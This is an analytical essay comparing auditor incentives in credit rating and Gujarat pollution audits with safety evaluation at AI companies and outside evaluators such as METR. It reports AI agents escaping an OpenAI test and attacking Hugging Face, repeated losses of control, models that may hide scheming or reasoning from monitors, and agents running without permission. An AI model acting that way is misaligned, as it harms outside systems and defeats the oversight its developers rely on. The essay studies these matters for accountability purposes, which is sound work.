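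For analysts at Moody's, a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy made promotion and other good career outcomes 35% to 66% more likely. The same increase in pessimism made them about 30% less likely, even at a given level of accuracy, while optimism had no clear benefit. Kisgen and colleagues consider their findings broadly consistent with those of Hong and Kubik, who found that both accuracy and optimism helped stock analysts' careers. Optimism may be rewarded more clearly in stock analysts because it can bring in new business, while a rating agency mainly has to avoid upsetting its existing clients.

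Analysts whose downgrades caused unusually large falls in share prices did worst. They were 36% to 53% less likely to have a good career outcome the following year, even though such a fall suggests that the analyst told investors something important that they didn't know. Kisgen and colleagues suggest that Moody's preferred its analysts to release bad news gradually. Downgraded companies were also about 50% more likely to get a new analyst, although the new analysts were no more generous. The results may not apply to other agencies, and Moody's may have been rewarding other qualities that go along with accuracy or tact. But an analyst at Moody's who discovered a serious and unsuspected risk in a client's bonds would have had some reason to publish it slowly.

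### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers who study credit ratings have to infer what a rating would have been under different incentives. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) were able to change auditors' incentives at random in the Indian state of Gujarat and measure the pollution themselves.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while taking and testing the samples properly at a typical textile factory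 would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
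- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

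Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of factories still under the old system. The table compares the two groups. The first two rows cover particulates (soot and dust) in the air, and the last covers all pollutants.

| | Old system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
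| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat checks showed that 59% did. As with the CDOs, results were made to fit a threshold. Auditors reported readings just below the limit even for some factories that were much cleaner, probably because making up a reading cost less than taking one. If so, those auditors could not have known whether they were hiding a violation.

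The changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the changed system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties, which were far more likely for extreme violations, so more honest reports increased the risk of punishment most for the worst polluters. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded ten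 times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% above the limit.

The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. Part of the difference in pollution comes from a few very dirty factories under the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues have good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the same factories had long records of violations.

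### Which changes made the difference

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat checks together because there were too few factories to test them separately. Its results therefore cannot show how much each change contributed.

Pay for accuracy started a year later, so its effect can be partly separated from that of the other changes. During the first year, reported pollution under the changed system gradually fell, as one would expect if factories were cleaning up. When the new pay rule began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations and then started falling again, with no such jump under the old system. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped beyond the effect of the other changes. But something else could have changed at the same time, and the jump doesn't show how well such pay would work for an auditor whom the factory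 could still dismiss.

Evidence on the repeat checks is more limited. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately after one of the factories they audited had been checked, apparently because they realised they could be checked again.

Higher fees alone would probably have done little. Auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings, and the audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income in either case. The higher fees also gave little reward for honesty, since Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

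They argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. Without checks, an assigned auditor on a flat fee could skip the measurements or take a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the samples, even an honest auditor might not be able to afford them. The arguments are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

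The researchers estimate that the changes cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Rating reform after 2008

Credit rating reforms mostly let clients keep choosing and paying the agencies. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then attorney general of New York, reached an agreement with the agencies that required banks to pay for ratings upfront. An agency would then be paid even if the bank disliked its rating, but it might still lose the bank's next deal.

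The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services an agency could sell to companies it rated, and called for issuers to disclose which agencies they had approached. Disclosure works well against rating shopping, since investors can ask why an agency that looked at a deal did not rate it, but it works poorly against catering, because an agency that gives the bank the rating it wants leaves no rejected rating to disclose. Griffin and colleagues recommended that agencies also publish their assumptions, their fees and every discretionary adjustment.

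The act required agencies to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, when an analyst joined a company that he or she had helped to rate, as The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy* describes. This rule targets the favours that Cornaggia and colleagues found, and it still lets banks hire good analysts. Kempf argues that any ban on job moves should cover only moves to firms the analyst has recently rated.

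European regulators tried to encourage competition between rating agencies. That could backfire, because a client with more agencies to choose from can put more pressure on each. Griffin and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that the quality of corporate bond ratings at Moody's and S&P fell as competition from Fitch increased.

The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would have been for a public body to assign rating agencies to securities. The SEC published a study of the idea in December 2012 but did not adopt it, and issuers went on choosing their raters. Investors could instead pay for ratings. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. But ratings are hard to sell to investors who can easily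 learn them without paying.

When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

### Checks on a rare outcome

The Gujarat checks worked partly because violations were common and easy to measure. Under the old system, about 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit, and a second sample taken ten days later could expose a false report. If an auditor lied about ten factories and each had an independent 20% chance of a check, there was an 89% chance that at least one false report would be checked.

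Nobody can check a credit rating by taking a second sample of a default that has not happened. If an agency gives AAA ratings to 100 independent tranches, each with a 0.08% chance of default over seven years, there is a 92% chance that none defaults in that time. If the agency has understated the risk tenfold, and each tranche really has a 0.8% chance of default, there is still a 45% chance that none does. Tranches that all depend on the same housing market provide even less evidence, because they tend to default together.

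A second team can repeat a rating or audit without waiting for the outcome. S&P's surveillance team did more or less this, and within six months it had produced less favourable figures that predicted later downgrades. Repeat checks eventually determined auditors' pay in Gujarat, but at S&P they seem to have had no effect on the ratings. An agency or regulator could copy the Gujarat rule by having an independent team redo a random sample of ratings and paying the first team according to how closely the two teams' ratings agree.

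Checking analysts' ratings against those of a second team would discourage deliberate leniency, but it would also reward analysts for guessing what the second team will think, as reciprocal scoring does in forecasting tournaments. If both teams use a model that leaves out the possibility of a national fall in house prices, they will agree on ratings that are wrong.

Duflo and colleagues mention another approach, from a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something to see whether the agent reports it. A regulator might send a rating agency a test portfolio with a serious hidden flaw, such as loans that all depend on one employer. This could show whether analysts look for rare dangers at all, and the regulator could repeat it as often as it liked, but it would work only for dangers the regulator had already thought of.

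Random assignment and central payment are the easiest parts of the Gujarat scheme to apply to rare events, because they don't require measuring the outcome. People have also proposed pooled fees for testing AI models. These measures remove the auditor's reason to please a client, but they give an auditor on a flat fee little reason to spend a month on a disaster that probably won't happen. In Gujarat, the checks and accuracy pay gave auditors a reason to do careful work.

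## Evaluation teams inside AI companies

Unlike the factories in Gujarat, which had to hire outside auditors, AI companies do most of the safety testing of their models themselves, so their evaluators are employees of the company they are judging and have no other clients.

Most companies that build the most capable models publish a safety framework, which lists the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. The main dangers in OpenAI's framework are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and the framework sets capability thresholds for each. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development.

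Evaluators test a new model with tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, such as breaking into a practice computer network. They also forecast when the company's models will reach the next threshold, because safeguards can take months to build. They write up the results in a system card, a public document the company issues with the model.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) identified who carried out each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards. Of the 519 evaluations, about 353 (68%) were internal. This tally counts a quick quiz the same as a month of expert attacks, so it doesn't show who did most of the work. Internal testing has advantages because employees know the model well and can test early versions of it, but readers of a system card have to take much of this testing on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information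 rarely shows exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

### What evaluators have to deliver

A manager can easily see whether a test finished before the release date, but not whether it was thorough. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A team that runs 30,000 test tasks has a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If it has time for only 1,000, the chance is just under 10%. The team will probably report, truthfully, that it saw nothing. Yet if the model handles 10 million tasks a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times a day. A careful team would add in the system card that 1,000 clean runs rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

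Crossing a threshold is expensive for the company, so evaluators may also feel pressure to keep a model under it. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 50%, the model's true rate is 52%, and each way of running the test measures it with a standard error of four points. A single run will put the model below the threshold 31% of the time. If the team runs the test in three independent ways and relies on the lowest result, a form of rating shopping inside one company, that rises to 67%. The example is invented, but readers could rule out this kind of selection only if the system card listed every run. An evaluator can also get a low score by not trying very hard to bring out what the model can do.

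Companies advertise their models' scores on tests of coding, mathematics and other skills. A safeguard that makes a model slower, or leads it to refuse harmless requests, can lower these scores, and none of the tests measure the accidents it prevents. An evaluator who recommends the safeguard is therefore asking colleagues to risk lower scores for a benefit they can't see.

AI companies can also base their safety standards on what their rivals do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to announce any such change. This is reasonable if holding back would achieve nothing, but it also allows one careless company to lower the standard for others, much as Moody's and S&P adjusted their ratings to match each other.

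### Testing to a release date

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation can let a team run many more tasks in a day, but it doesn't give people more time to think of dangers that nobody has written a test for.

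More serious evidence appeared in July 2026, when AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November, states that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

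Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times report that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said no extra protections followed. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

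The Times saw the messages, so the evidence for the exchange is good, but the claim that nothing changed comes from anonymous employees. Their warning was about the security of the tests, and the exchange doesn't show that anyone altered an evaluation's results. Still, it is a fairly clear case of executives putting a release date ahead of a known danger. The employees had looked for the danger and reported it. As with Keynes's players, who know there are too few chairs, more information would not have helped unless the executives had been willing to act on it.

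In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on records of the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). This suggests that better monitoring was feasible, though a monitor is much easier to build when its designers have already studied the attack.

### Who has the power to stop a model

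OpenAI's main group for judging catastrophic risks was its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the attack, and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and said that the team still existed and that the leads for each danger all reported to the head of safety.

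Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning implies that a company should separate evaluation from jobs in which success means shipping a product. S&P's surveillance team, which never dealt with the banks, made less favourable assumptions than the team that did. But placing evaluators with the engineers also has advantages, because they may see problems sooner and, as The Next Web points out, a central team can file away the warnings it receives.

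In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because it had found that the model's cyber capabilities reached a critical threshold. This is important evidence that internal evaluators don't always find what their employer wants. Somebody reported a very expensive result, and the company acted on it while preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, so ignoring a cyber threshold would have been unusually hard to defend. The decision is weaker evidence of what the company would do after several years without such an attack.

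### Shares, careers and bonuses

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which gives evaluators a financial stake in the products they test. Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million in shares, and fixing a danger would delay a model by a month and lower the company's value by 0.5%. The delay would cost the evaluator $10,000. Releasing the model without the fix carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cut the company's value by 30%, an expected loss of $6,000 for the evaluator. As a shareholder, the evaluator is better off if the model is released on time.

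The delay may still be worthwhile for the public. If the accident would do ten times as much harm to outsiders as to shareholders, the delay would prevent an expected loss equal to 3.3% of the company's value at a cost of 0.5%. Shares make employees care about accidents only to the extent that the company pays for the damage. An accident that would cut the company's value by 60%, for example, would make delay worthwhile for the evaluator too. A stock market listing may shorten employees' horizons further by letting them sell before the accident.

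Shares can also affect what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between the right to criticise the company and shares they had already earned. Some stood to lose millions of dollars. Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين* reports that one former employee, who refused to sign, said the shares were worth several times their family's net worth. OpenAI apologised, said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, and released former employees from the agreements unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. The episode shows that the company could once use shares to discourage criticism, but it is weak evidence about its current contracts.

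AI companies normally keep individual evaluators' pay and the reasons for their promotions private. To measure how pay affects findings, researchers would need to match evaluators' pay records to their test results, including unpublished ones. Researchers had comparable records for the Moody's analysts whose downgrades hurt their careers. Without such records for AI evaluators, outsiders can describe the evaluators' incentives but can't say how strongly they respond to them.

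Reorganisations are a rough guide to career prospects, and a researcher who wants to spend years studying a rare danger has reason to wonder whether the job will last that long. OpenAI had already dissolved two safety groups, Superalignment and one for "AGI readiness", before the disputed change to Preparedness. The last head of Preparedness held the post for about five months before moving to a narrower job. Nobody seems to have been laid off when the team's work was divided.

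A company could instead pay people for safety results. Microsoft tried something similar with computer security. In May 2024, after a US government review board called its security culture inadequate, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received $5.2 million, about half what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, most of it in shares. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations.

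One later breach can't show that the pay rule failed, since nobody knows how many breaches it prevented. The figures do show that a security bonus can be small next to a grant of shares. The bonus's design also matters, because paying evaluators for a year without incidents would give them a reason to stop looking for incidents. Paying them to find dangers that a second team could confirm would be closer to the Gujarat scheme, although it would favour dangers that are easy to demonstrate.

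### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on making its models safe and keeping them under human control. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI. OpenAI had allowed METR to examine its records of the attack.

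The former employees' accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." He took this to suggest that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, was told that she had accessed an executive's email.

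OpenAI said that all three safety researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public, but did not say what it was.

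The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported details of Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to reveal less of its reasoning. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the investigation.

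Much of the dispute is about whether this was ordinary work. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Wang said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to the executive's inbox, and that she reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI told the Journal the access itself was not the problem.

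In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The timing makes that suspicion understandable. But a company looking for a leak would naturally question people who had regular contact with outsiders, and those people would often be its most outspoken safety researchers. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

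The effect on remaining staff depends partly on what they believe happened. Suppose an employee has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that talking to an outside evaluator adds half a percentage point to the chance of being dismissed. The expected cost of the conversation is then $10,000, even if the dismissals were entirely justified. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but it is what one would expect when staff don't know which conversations are allowed. In an open letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

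They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop its outside evaluators, but that has not happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with four of them, including METR, in November. However, at least one of the four must involve OpenAI before talking in depth with employees the company has not approved in advance. In late October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the dismissals. According to Constantin, the members asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

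OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Later a member of its economic research team left, accusing the company of silencing research, which OpenAI denied. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes an internal message in which chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. He said this did not mean avoiding hard subjects. A company with this view may have good reasons to act before it publishes, but it also has an interest in what its researchers conclude.

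### What AI evaluators share with fund managers and raters

The clearest similarity with finance is that careful and careless work can look the same for years, as it did for the two forecasters reviewed every three years. A manager who judges evaluators by whether accidents follow the releases they tested will learn very little about the quality of those tests, even though the manager can easily see which evaluators delayed a release.

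AI companies can also defend themselves by pointing to each other when something goes wrong. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that after California sued, an OpenAI spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major lab had found. Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed that their own AI had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems. This defence protected Scharfstein and Stein's managers when they made the same mistake as everyone else. It did not spare OpenAI a lawsuit, perhaps because OpenAI had the largest known number of incidents. A company is still in danger if it does worse than its peers, so it has an incentive to be about as careful as they are.

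In one respect, an evaluator employed by an AI company is in a weaker position than a credit rating agency. An agency that refuses one bank's deal still has other clients, but an evaluator who raises concerns about a model can lose a salary, unvested shares and access to the model all at once. Other labs and nonprofits may want to hire someone with those skills, which limits the damage, but the evaluator can no longer monitor the original model.

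### Where the comparison fails

Many AI safety researchers took their jobs because they were already worried about catastrophe. Balesni said publicly, while working at OpenAI, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the American government to slow the most advanced AI development, and guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading labs. Such researchers are less likely than a typical fund manager to ignore a rare disaster for a bonus. They are more like the Milan participants who reported orange shells even when it cost them money. But the researchers' worry could also lead them to overrate weak evidence of danger, and an employer that found them inconvenient could hire different people.

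AI evaluators can also gain a reputation by finding a danger. In the laboratory, a reporter who named the unlikely colour had to wait for confirmation from the core. An evaluator who shows a model breaking out of a test network has proof immediately, and colleagues can repeat the demonstration. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a widely cited 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, with co-authors who included leaders of several major AI companies. Warning about a danger had not kept them from getting good jobs. But this works only for dangers that someone can demonstrate. An evaluator who thinks there is a 1% chance of losing control of next year's models has nothing comparable to show, and is in much the same position as the economist who sees a small risk of a crisis.

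Near misses are also much more common in AI than they were in the mortgage market before 2008. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though no court has ruled on the state's claims. A company with that many incidents has many chances to learn which evaluators predicted problems. It could reward them long before a catastrophe, just as Gujarat's auditors could earn more for accurate readings without waiting for a factory's pollution to kill people. This works only if the company notices the incidents and records who warned of them.

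Public commitments should also help. An AI company with a safety framework has said in advance what will make it hold back a model, and an evaluator can cite that promise in an argument with a product manager. A bank in 2006 had not told the public at what level of risk it would stop selling mortgage securities. But the AI company usually decides whether its model has reached the threshold, which weakens the commitment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on outside evaluation, and all three leave room for judgement, with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "when available and feasible."

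California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also gives some AI evaluators specific protection. It forbids large AI developers to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Employees who take a concern to a private research group such as METR don't get the same protection. The law also requires reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, so it gives little help to an employee who only half suspects one. An evaluator may need weeks of further testing to meet that standard, and there may not be enough time before the release date.

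## Outside evaluators of AI models

An outside evaluator can depend on an AI company without taking any of its money. The company cannot fire the evaluator or withhold their shares, but it controls nearly everything the evaluator needs, including unreleased models, internal records and time with its engineers.

### Where the money comes from

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed the Hugging Face attack, is funded mostly by donations. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. AI companies give it access to their models and a significant amount of free usage. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little by advising the European Union's AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments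 of about $71 million in six months. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the attack, in line with its usual policy (METR, 2026).

Other outside evaluators include Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against the people who use and train them, and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models. Vals AI, a commercial firm, compares models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work. A firm like this can sell to businesses that use AI as well as to the companies that build it, and a business choosing a model wants to know its faults. But buyers can easily share test results, so the evaluator may struggle to find enough customers, as rating agencies paid by investors did.

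In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

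Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic, which announced in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its model, Claude, and that Accenture would set up a consulting practice built around it (Anthropic, 2025). A harsh report could therefore damage the partnership as well as the evaluation contract. Since 2002, American law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI evaluators, who could not sell advice or repairs to a company they evaluate.

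On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter. They called for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have no owners or governors from the leading AI companies, no other significant business with those companies, and no payment that depends on findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, but it has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small testing firm could.

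Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have no clients to please, but politicians set their budgets and may want the country's AI companies to do well. Kalkar and colleagues also mention political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps as reasons to keep the oversight of evaluators somewhat independent of government. The same problems would affect a government team that tests models itself, particularly if it competes with AI companies for staff.

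### Influence without payment

The simplest way to influence an evaluation is to limit access. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's team could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face attack or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had OpenAI's consent. The experts want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony.

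Limited access can also restrict what an honest test can find. Apollo Research has warned that a model's tendency to scheme can grow during training and then disappear from view, because the model stops stating its reasons openly. An evaluator with access to only the finished model could miss this, even with excellent tests and plenty of time.

Companies have good reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

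Evaluators also need enough time. METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six after OpenAI agreed to further visits. Even so, the attack had left so many records that the team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the review, but it could have declined under the agreement.

The company may then influence what the evaluator publishes. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part in the review, says OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. The reviewers also edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. As a safeguard, they stated at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the two sides agreeing on how to describe it. Readers can use this statement to judge how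 worried to be about the redactions, though it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR is unusually open in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) about a subtler pressure, the wish to be invited back. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and confidential information so that METR could assess the risks from their AI agents. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR let any of them withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and says it did so partly because its work relies on good relationships with companies. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

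If companies can withdraw from an assessment without public notice, the public record can be misleading even when every published assessment is accurate. Suppose 30% of assessments find something serious, and half of the companies with serious findings withdraw. Only about 18% of the published assessments will then contain a serious finding. There is no sign that any company withdrew this way from METR's pilot, but the public would not know if one had.

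METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment. That standard is reasonable for ordinary criticisms but riskier for rare dangers, because early evidence of them is usually hard to defend and its relevance may become clear only later.

METR appears willing to criticise a company it wants to keep working with. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that one catastrophic risk was very low. The criticism didn't end the relationship, as METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn. Anthropic might have found a small, little-known evaluator easier to drop.

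The prospect of a future job can create the same kind of pressure. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' own staff. An evaluator may hope to join the company or may have friends there. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, or one of its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. But a waiting period makes evaluation a less attractive career. At Moody's, the prospect of a bank job seems to have made analysts more accurate overall, even though some favoured their future employers.

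### Donors with similar worries

Philanthropic funding frees evaluators from having to please the company they evaluate, but they can come to depend on a few large donors instead. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34.6 million from one donor, Coefficient Giving, since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI mainly measures AI progress and does not audit companies, but evaluators in the same field often seek funding from the same foundations. METR's published list of funders is more varied.

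Donors who worry about catastrophe are in one respect ideal funders of research on rare outcomes. They don't profit from releasing a model quickly, and they can pay for years of research into a danger that no commercial client would ask about. Much of this work would probably not exist without them.

Donors' beliefs affect which dangers evaluators study. If the main donors fear that people will lose control of AI, evaluators have a reason to specialise in that and neglect, say, a slow build-up of errors in hospital software. They may also have some reason to keep finding that the donors' fear is justified. METR's risk report, however, doesn't look like an attempt to alarm donors. It concluded that AI agents at the companies could plausibly have started to run without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

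Having several evaluators is also less useful when they share beliefs. Suppose five evaluators each have a 30% chance of overlooking a danger. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overlook it about 0.2% of the time. If they learned the same approach from the same small community and share one blind spot, that figure could be as high as 30%. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that the field could become a "monoculture" for this reason.

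David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A rule against company donations would not remove these ties. The ties do not prove bias, since METR has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning, but that rejection would probably not reassure a government that distrusted the whole community.

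### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in a company's offices and have access like an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. They can ask an engineer how a safeguard works, compare the answer with the written policy, and then test the safeguard. This makes it harder for the company to show them only its best work.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. The review of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI followed that summer. Charnock and colleagues describe both cases. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. Both monitoring tests found previously unknown weaknesses, which is good evidence that outsiders can find things a company's own staff have missed.

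In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently and giving them desks, company laptops and access similar to that of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access.

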